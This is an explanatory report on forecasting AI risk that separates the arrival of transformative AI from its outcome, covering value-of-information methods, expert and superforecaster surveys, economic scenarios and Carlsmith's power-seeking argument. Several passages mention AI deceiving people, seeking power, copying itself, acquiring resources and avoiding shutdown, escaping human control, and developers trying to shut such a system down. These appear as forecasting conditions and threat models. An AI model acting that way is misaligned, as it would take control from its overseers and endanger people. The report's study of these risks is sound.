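These examples make it hard to put chips, export controls or forecasts in a single category. Separating their effects is easier. In the earlier example, a race between companies multiplied the chance of arrival by 1.4 and the chance of a catastrophe after arrival by 1.5.

In the two-period example, the extra chips made arrival 1.65 times as likely and catastrophe after arrival only 1.08 times as likely. The chips changed both, but most of their effect on the overall chance of catastrophe came from making arrival more likely.

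Separating the two effects also helps with the argument over a ban on training. If a ban reduces the chance of arrival by 2035 from 60% to 40%, it makes a catastrophe from such an arrival more likely only if it raises the risk after arrival by more than half, for example from 20% to above 30%. But someone who thinks transformative AI will arrive eventually, with or without a ban, may care about the whole century. Over that period the ban barely changes the chance of arrival, so even a small increase in the risk after arrival makes it harmful. Two people could therefore agree about how many chips will accumulate and how fast takeoff will be, and still disagree about the ban because they are considering different periods.

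## What have studies of conditional forecasts found?

Since 2022, researchers have asked AI experts, superforecasters and economists how much a piece of news, such as a new data center or a failed safety test, would change their forecasts. Most of these studies are small, and none fully separates the effect on the arrival of transformative AI from the effect on its outcome, but they give some evidence of where people disagree.

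### Value of information

The value of information of a question is how much a forecaster expects its answer to reduce uncertainty about another question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Let q be the chance that the answer to the first question is yes, and let p₁ and p₀ be the forecasts of the event after a yes and after a no. Then

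value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

In the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, and it fell to 5% if verification worked and rose to 15% if it failed. The forecast's entropy is 0.469 bits at 10%, 0.286 at 5% and 0.610 at 15%. The last two average 0.448, so learning whether verification works reduces the entropy by 0.021 bits on average. Learning whether the supply of chips and power grows as planned, which moves the forecast to 14% or 6%, reduces it by 0.013 bits.

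Verification is therefore more informative than chips about whether there will be a catastrophe. But the order reverses for the full outcome O, which includes "no arrival": chips score 0.119 bits, as before, and verification only 0.023. A question about O is partly a question about arrival. For any condition C, the total splits in two:

I(C; O) = I(C; arrival) + I(C; O given arrival)

Here I stands for value of information, which is the same as the mutual information used earlier to measure specificity. The last term is the information that C adds once the forecaster knows whether transformative AI has arrived. If it hasn't, C adds nothing, so the term equals the probability of arrival times the information C adds if it has arrived. For verification, this is 0.5 × 0.047, or 0.023 bits.

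| | About arrival | About what follows | Total about O | About catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power supply | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.013 |
| Verification | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Most studies of AI risk have measured something like the last column, which is a separate calculation. They ask people how an event would change the probability they assign to a catastrophe. The answer combines the event's effect on whether transformative AI arrives with its effect on what follows, so a condition that only makes arrival more likely can score more than half as much as one that only changes what follows. To separate the two effects, a researcher would also have to ask how the event changes the probability of arrival.

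Dai and colleagues used value of information to test whether AI models can find useful questions. They had eight models write a smaller question for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, to be settled within a 30-day window. They compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the smaller question's answer became known with its average price in the 24 hours after.

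This shows only what happened after the actual answer, whereas the formula needs the forecasts after both. Dai and colleagues get around this by scoring each change from a price p to a new price p′ as

p′ × log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log₂ [(1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

On this scale, a move from 10% to 15% scores 0.018 bits and a move from 10% to 5% scores 0.024. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.021, which is the value of information of verification. Averaging over many questions therefore gives the right result, even though each question has only one observed answer. Subtracting the new entropy from the old would also work on average, but the result for a single question can be negative, as it is here when news that verification has failed makes the forecaster less certain whether a catastrophe will happen.

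More capable models generally wrote more informative questions (correlation 0.90). But even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used randomly timed price changes. It seems hard to know in advance which news will matter, even a month ahead and with market prices to measure its effect. Researchers can't rely on market prices for extinction by 2100, so they have to ask people how much they think they would change their minds.

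### What would change a forecast of extinction?

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each to name events that would greatly change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules for settling them. They collected most of the responses in 2023, so the results reflect what people believed then.

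Rating a question properly took about 20 minutes, so the researchers chose 13 questions for the main survey, including two popular ones from Metaculus. Eight superforecasters answered all or nearly all 13, and 11 experts each answered a few chosen at random. The average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. A later survey for the superforecasters included two more of the interview questions and eight more from forecasting platforms.

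McCaslin and colleagues report value of information as a percentage of the maximum, which is what someone would gain by learning for certain whether AI causes extinction. This makes it fairer to compare a person who initially gives extinction from AI a 0.25% probability with one who gives it 17%. In the invented example, the maximum is 0.469 bits, so verification would score 4.5% of the maximum and chips 2.8%.

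| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their savings or similar | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
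| By 2070, investment in AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The US limits computing capacity before 2050 (from a platform) | 0.13% | Not asked |

The question of whether machines will match humans before 2040 is mostly about when AI gains capabilities. The superforecasters thought a yes was about as likely as not, but on average it would not have changed their estimate of the risk of extinction. These answers could be consistent, because machines that didn't match humans by 2040 could still do so well before 2100. For the experts, the question was one of the more informative ones, though it scored less than half as much as the questions on alignment and investment and on alignment and AGI.

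The score for limits on computing capacity is weak evidence about whether a strict national limit would matter, because the question counts any legal limit in the United States, even one imposed by a local government. A yes might therefore have almost no effect on arrival. The question on high investment combines a condition that raises the chance of arrival with two that may affect the outcome. A yes requires that the world has spent $1 trillion on compute for machine learning, that most of an expert panel strongly agrees alignment looks difficult, and that Congress mentions AI safety much less than it mentioned Covid in 2021. The experts said a yes would make extinction about four times as likely, but they weren't asked how much of that increase came from the spending and how much from the neglect of safety.

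None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order of the rows could easily change in a larger study. The 3.55% in the second row depends on one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The ratings also changed a lot over time. The revenue question came second among the questions for 2030 in the main survey, but in a round two months earlier, when the same people spent a minute on each question, everyone who rated it gave it a score of zero.

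The study did find that, among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which choose questions because people want to know the answers, rather than to find the best clues to extinction.

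The two sets also differed in subject matter. Of 265 AI questions on the platforms, 72% concerned capabilities or investment, 18% alignment and 10% harm from AI. Among the 75 interview questions, the shares were 59%, 35% and 33%. Some questions fell into more than one category. (The study's summary gives 48% for capabilities and investment on the platforms, but that is a share of all category labels, not of questions.) Someone who followed only the platforms in 2023 would have seen many forecasts about AI's capabilities and relatively few about its safety.

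### Why "no aligned AGI" is ambiguous

The experts' highest-rated question was whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. The answer is no if some system passes two tests of ability and does well on the best alignment tests, and most leading safety researchers are convinced that it is truly aligned. Otherwise the answer is yes, which could mean either that AGI exists but nobody has aligned it, or that nobody has built AGI.

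The first is a bad sign for what follows the arrival of AGI, and the second means that AGI has not arrived. On average, the experts said a yes answer would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely, and the superforecasters said it would make extinction slightly less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken a yes to mean probably no AGI of any kind.

Two people could give opposite answers even if they agreed completely about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose both put the risk of extinction at 40% if AGI exists and none is aligned, 2% if there is an aligned AGI, and zero if there is no AGI. They disagree only about which of these will happen:

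| | No AGI | AGI, none aligned | Aligned AGI | Risk now | Risk if "no aligned AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 40% | 50% | 17% | 32% |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 2% | 38% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The first forecaster expects an unaligned AGI in four-fifths of the futures with no aligned AGI, so a yes nearly doubles the risk. The second expects no AGI at all in almost all such futures, so a yes slightly lowers it. A researcher who saw only the last two columns might conclude that the second forecaster didn't think alignment mattered.

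It would be better to ask separately whether AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, whether any AGI will be aligned. The first question is about arrival, and the second is about a condition that may determine the outcome. The existing wording could become less ambiguous with time, because once some system passes both tests of ability, only the alignment requirements can still lead to a yes.

### Agreement on arrival, disagreement on risk

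A second study by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, comes closer to separating the arrival of transformative AI from its outcome. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated one another. The study's definition of existential catastrophe included an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

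The debate changed forecasts very little. The median skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%, though many who moved gave reasons other than the debate. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The skeptics and the concerned participants didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires AI that powerful, the risk after arrival is roughly 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% / 0.88). These figures are approximate because each divides one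 median by another. If the groups swapped their forecasts of arrival, the concerned group's overall risk would rise only from 20% to about 20.5% and the skeptics' would hardly change, so by this measure nearly all of the disagreement is about what follows arrival.

But that conclusion depends on the definition of arrival. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. By that definition, the groups disagree a great deal about arrival too. If, for illustration, the skeptics gave it a 5% chance by 2100 and the concerned group 80%, the risk after arrival would be 2.4% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. Those estimates differ by a factor of about ten instead of 170, and the rest of the disagreement would be about whether AI arrives by 2100.

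The participants also looked for "cruxes," questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their views. Near-term economic effects and many measures of capability were weak cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should on average reduce their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

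Answers could still change an individual's forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues found that for at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle. They illustrate this with a question that has a 20% chance of a yes. Someone who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe would go down to about 6% after a yes and up to about 30% after a no. The answers would narrow the gap between the groups less, because skeptics and concerned participants would often respond to different news. The skeptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behavior, while the concerned group was more interested in alignment research.

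The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because all eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees survey had taken part in the debate, and the survey's experts came from the same list of candidates as the debate's. Both studies also compare concerned experts with skeptics who are mainly superforecasters, so nobody can tell whether the groups differ because of their expertise, their forecasting skill or the views the researchers chose them for.

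### Do warning incidents raise the estimated risk?

An incident in which AI does serious harm short of a catastrophe could reasonably raise or lower a forecast of catastrophe. It is evidence that AI systems are dangerous, but it may also frighten governments and companies into making them safer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe after transformative AI arrives at 10%, and thinks an incident is twice as likely in futures that lead to one. The evidence from the incident alone raises the forecast to about 18%. If the forecaster also expects the response to prevent half of those catastrophes, the forecast falls to about 9%, slightly below the original 10%.

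In the conditional-trees survey, warning incidents raised the estimated risk on average. Given evidence that an AI system had deceived people, superforecasters judged extinction about 3.2 times as likely and experts 1.1 times. If a system had sought power and its developers had tried to shut it down, the two groups judged extinction 2.4 and 1.4 times as likely, respectively. But when asked about AI shutting many people out of voting, travel or their savings, one of the eight superforecasters lowered their estimate and three didn't change theirs.

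The wording of a question can determine which effect people consider. The question about a million deaths specified that the world's response would do little to prevent a repeat, which ruled out the most hopeful interpretation. On average, the superforecasters said a yes answer would make extinction 23 times as likely. The expert who suggested the question about people being shut out of voting and other activities had also specified an inadequate response, but the final version left this out, so each person had to guess what would happen next.

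The debate between skeptics and concerned participants also shows that an expected response can lower someone's estimate. Six of the concerned participants became less worried during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. But the concerned group would also become less worried if METR found no dangerous capabilities by 2030, so finding them would make the group more worried. A future study could separate the two effects by asking about the same incident twice, once with a strong response and once with none.

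### Economic forecasts with and without rapid progress

The largest of these studies, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), is about the economy rather than extinction. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

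Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It reduces years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

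The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

The respondents then forecast the US economy both overall and under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecasts for about 2050, first overall and then under the rapid scenario.

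| | Annual GDP growth | Adults in the labor force | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% | 75% → 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 75% → 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75% |
| Public | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% | 75% → 80% |

These are large changes. At the economists' growth rates, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. In early 2026, 62% of American adults were in the labor force, so 55% would be a fall of seven percentage points. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to other causes such as an aging population.

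But no group's median comes close to the growth of around 30% a year that some economists have considered possible. The economists in the survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity, and also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. On these forecasts, AI could surpass humans at most tasks without changing the economy as much as Karnofsky's shorter definition of transformative AI requires, though it may well meet his longer one. So if transformative AI is defined by capability, its arrival may not bring explosive growth. However, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

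The economists were also less certain about growth when they assumed rapid AI progress. The standard deviation of their combined forecast of growth around 2030 was 1.98 percentage points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.49 overall.

The survey applied something like the hold-fixed test to policies by asking how much each would change the economy if AI progress were rapid. Economists thought paying to retrain displaced workers would raise the share of adults in the labor force in 2030 by about one percentage point in the rapid scenario, compared with half a point overall. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two points in either case. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise labor force participation the most, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public.

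### What do economists disagree about?

Economists' growth forecasts might differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to measure each source of disagreement. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, combined the distributions, and split the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts.

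| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

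Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between them. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy within a given scenario accounts for over 50 times as much of the remaining variance as disagreement about which scenario will occur. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about how soon it will come. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI progress and largely agree about the economics.

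The economists' disagreement about the pace of AI matters little to their growth forecasts, partly because they agree that even rapid progress wouldn't have an enormous effect. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the 13.3-point gap between those probabilities changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same gap would change the forecast by about 3.7 points. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth.

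The second row of the table also combines disagreement about highly capable AI with disagreement about growth in the slow and moderate scenarios, which economists gave a combined chance of 86%. Some of the disagreement about those two scenarios is probably about immigration, aging or trade. The method has a technical weakness too, because the researchers asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario and had to infer the range for the other two combined. For 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, the inferred range was mathematically impossible, and the researchers left those answers out.

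The wording of the scenarios could also affect the results. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may therefore imagine different capabilities, for example if one expects robots to be as good as AI researchers and the other expects them to lag far behind. Their economic forecasts would then differ partly for that reason, but the analysis would count the difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could weaken their conclusion but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the literal scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

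Even the slow scenario requires substantial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, but that measure allows for many failures, and the scenario requires AI to be as reliable as a person. A forecaster who expects excellent software and very clumsy robots in 2030 has to decide which matters more before choosing a scenario. Separate questions about software, research and robotics would avoid this problem and show which kind of progress affects the economic forecasts.

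The Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel answered questions about the same three scenarios in February 2026. Its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the economic survey did, but made very similar economic forecasts. This fits the finding that expectations about the pace of AI have little influence on economic forecasts, though the two groups could also share a mistaken assumption about how much very capable AI would change the economy.

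## How should a forecast be built when arrival is likely and the outcome is open?

People who work on AI often sum up its dangers with their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. A single number also combines two questions, how likely transformative AI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Someone who gives 10% may think that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive but would usually be deadly, or that it is nearly certain to arrive and would usually be safe. Forecasters can keep the questions separate by estimating each probability, calculating the overall number from them, and publishing both estimates.

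### Five steps

1. Write down what counts as arrival, and a list of outcomes that covers every possibility without overlap. Choose when to judge the outcome, such as ten years after arrival.
2. Forecast the chance of arrival in each of several periods, and the chance that it doesn't happen in any of them.
3. For each period, assume that transformative AI arrives then, and forecast the outcomes.
4. List the conditions that would change each number, and estimate by how much.
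5. Multiply the parts, add up the results, and publish the parts along with the total.

The invented forecast below follows the first three steps. Arrival means AI can do the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labor. This is part of Karnofsky's longer definition. The last three columns assume arrival in the period shown.

| Arrival | Chance | AI escapes human control | A small group takes power | Neither |
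|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 45% | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 12% | 20% | 68% |
| 2041–2100 | 12% | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Not by 2100 | 8% | | | |

The chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100 and escapes control is 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 14%. Dividing this by the 92% chance of arrival gives a 15% chance of escape if it arrives by then. The forecaster should publish all three figures and the table. A reader who thinks early arrival is less likely can then change the second column and keep the rest.

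For the fourth step, Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests choosing a related event, estimating its probability, and estimating the outcome's probability with and without it. In Molly's example, a forecaster first guesses 10% but gets 13% from this exercise. That could happen if the event has a 20% chance and the outcome has a 45% chance with it and a 5% chance without it, since 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.13. The first guess is inconsistent with the other estimates, so the forecaster has to revise either the guess or those estimates.

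Molly rules out any condition whose criteria overlap with the outcome's. "An AI system escapes and causes a disaster" is a poor condition for forecasting an escape, because it already includes the escape. Forecasters also differ on which conditions are separate. One may treat competent audits and a competent emergency response as two conditions, while another sees both as signs of a capable government and should count them only once.

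### Carlsmith's argument in two parts

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy, make plans to achieve goals, and understand how power would help them do so. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070.

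| Premise | Chance, if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways their developers didn't intend and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
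| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5%. Premises 1 and 2 give the probability that such systems arrive, 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. The other four give the probability of catastrophe if they arrive, 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.10.

Progress since 2021 might convince a forecaster that these systems are almost certain to arrive by 2070. If the forecaster raises the probability of arrival to 95% and leaves the other four figures the same, the total goes from 5.1% to 9.4%. Even certainty about arrival would raise it only to 9.9%. A forecaster who was certain of arrival and also raised premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 80% each would get about 40%.

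Whether premise 2 belongs with arrival is debatable. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because people might do most tasks with collections of specialized systems that don't plan or pursue goals. Such systems could still transform the economy. If arrival includes them, premise 2 helps determine the outcome instead, and the split becomes about 65% for arrival and 8% for the outcome, with the product still 5%.

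The last four figures may also change if arrival comes sooner. When explaining the 40% for premise 3, Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. A forecaster who now expects arrival by 2030 can't count on most of those years, which is why the third step is to forecast outcomes separately for each period.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gives only the new total. A higher chance of arrival can't fully explain the increase, because the original probabilities for the last four premises limit the total to 9.9%. Carlsmith must also have raised at least one of those four, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the argument, which might add a percentage point or two according to the original report. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith gave a double-digit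 percentage chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Carlsmith now distinguishes "capability restraint" (slowing or halting the development of the most advanced AI) from "safety progress" (learning to make it safe). In the invented table above, restraint that shifted 20 percentage points of arrival probability from 2027–2030 to 2031–2040 would lower the overall chance of an escape from 13.8% to 12.2%. Safety progress that cut every figure in the escape column by a quarter would lower it to 10.4%. Carlsmith sees restraint largely as a way to gain time for safety progress, so the two aren't independent. If nobody used the extra years well, the risk in the later periods would be higher than the table shows.

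Multiplying best guesses can also hide how uncertain they are. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain are this uncertain, and prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Suppose a forecaster has four equally plausible models of AI, and three of them put the risk after arrival at 1% while the fourth puts it at 61%. The average is 16%, though no model gives a figure close to that. Someone who has to set a safety budget today should still use 16%, because it counts the 61% estimate in proportion to its probability. The spread is worth reporting too, because it shows how useful it would be to find out which model is right.

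### Do long chains make events look too unlikely?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain than Carlsmith's, and all ten of its stages concern arrival. The paper, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, sets a high bar. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already be using it on a large scale.

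| Stage | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| AI costs under $25 an hour to do a human's work | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% | 90% |
| Caution by AI or its developers doesn't | 90% | 95% |
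| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make almost anything look improbable, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any stage a 99% chance, so every extra stage pulls the total down. Ten stages at 80% each give a total of about 11%.

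A forecast that multiplies the chances of successive stages will be too low if it ignores that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be above 50%. If the chances at each stage had risen from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have been 14%.

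A chain can also leave out alternative routes. Suppose AI becomes affordable once software and chips together make it 10,000 times cheaper, and each is equally likely to contribute a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. A forecaster who requires a factor of at least 100 from each gets a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. But a factor of 1,000 from one makes up for a factor of 10 from the other, so six of the nine combinations reach 10,000 and the correct probability is 67%.

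Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both criticisms. They kept most stages general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and they combined a range for software with a range for hardware to estimate running costs. They also say each percentage assumes success at the earlier stages. For example, they would have given chip production a much lower chance if they hadn't assumed AGI was on its way, and they thought approaching AGI would make war more likely. They offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that their method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

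Carlsmith defends chains more generally, pointing out that a forecaster who doesn't break a claim into parts may overlook how much it requires. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that giving up on splitting claims isn't a solution. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admits this is weak confirmation, because someone who has already worked through six premises will tend to choose three figures that match the earlier result.

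The 41% for 2100 shows that the method can give a high answer, but not that the percentages for 2043 are right. Several of them now look too low. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so 60% seems low for the algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development, because electricity had helped people produce more electricity, and computer chips more chips, without causing an explosion of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, is evidence against them, though a doubling is far from an explosion. This speedup should raise the chances of both better algorithms and lower running costs. The figure for robots needs less revision. Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown makes a deliberate delay somewhat more plausible.

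The chances of avoiding a delay also depend on how soon AGI is expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would arrive close to that year, so a few years' disruption could push it past 2043. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the risks from war, pandemic and depression. News of faster progress should therefore raise most of the ten figures at once.

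Suppose a forecaster gives the first five stages 90%, 70%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and halves every risk of delay. The overall probability becomes 8%, or 14% if robots aren't necessary. That is 20 to 35 times the original estimate, which now looks far too low. The new estimate is still lower than many other forecasts, partly because few of them require AI to do nearly all human work by the deadline.

A long chain of conditions can also exaggerate a risk. Someone who lists eight things that must go right after arrival, and gives each a 90% chance, will conclude that a good outcome has only a 43% chance. It is sensible to estimate the chance of a good outcome directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

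### Would causing the event have the same effect?

If governments tend to order emergency audits of AI companies when something is already wrong, the risk of catastrophe may be higher in futures with audits even if the audits don't add to the risk. A government would then be mistaken to treat the higher risk as a reason not to order them.

Suppose that transformative AI has arrived and that a dangerous system exists in 40% of such futures. The government orders audits in 75% of the futures with a dangerous system and in 10% of those without one. A dangerous system causes a catastrophe 50% of the time without audits and 30% of the time with them. Other systems never cause one.

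| Risk of catastrophe | Audits | No audits |
|---|---|---|
| If the forecaster learns what the government chose | 25% | 8% |
| If the choice had nothing to do with the danger | 12% | 20% |

Before any news, the risk of catastrophe is 14%. A forecaster who hears that the government has ordered audits should raise it to 25%, because the order is a sign of danger. But the risk would be 12% if the government always ordered audits and 20% if it never did. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the 12% is written P(catastrophe given *do*(audits)), which distinguishes the effect of ordering audits from what the order indicates about the danger.

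The value of information has the same limitation. It measures how strongly two events go together, and Molly doesn't use it to capture causes. A condition with a high score is worth watching, but changing it might not affect the outcome.

To estimate the effect of audits, a researcher can ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether the government orders them, and to give one forecast for each result. The toss is unrelated to how dangerous the systems are, so any difference between the two forecasts must come from the audits.

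### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone puts the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035 at 60%, and the chance of a catastrophe within five years of such an arrival at 10%. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2035, the arrival forecast scores 0.36 and the conditional forecast gets no score. A prediction market would normally refund bets on the conditional forecast.

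The forecaster could instead publish the product of the two probabilities, a 6% chance that transformative AI arrives and a catastrophe follows. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, this forecast scores 0.0036, which is nearly perfect. But someone who gave arrival a 6% chance and was certain it would end in catastrophe would get the same score, so a good score for the product isn't evidence that a forecaster understands what would follow arrival.

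Even if transformative AI arrives, there will be only one result, which is little evidence for judging whether a forecaster who said 10% was more accurate than one who said 30%. Past forecasts of arrival dates aren't reassuring either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier failed predictions.

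The best remedy is probably to ask conditional questions whose conditions are met often. For example, if a company releases a model that sets a new record on a major benchmark, will outside testers find a way around its safeguards within three months? Ten such releases would give ten forecasts to score. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who do well on short, precise questions may still do badly on long-term ones about AGI. A good record would therefore justify only modest confidence in the same person's forecast of a catastrophe.

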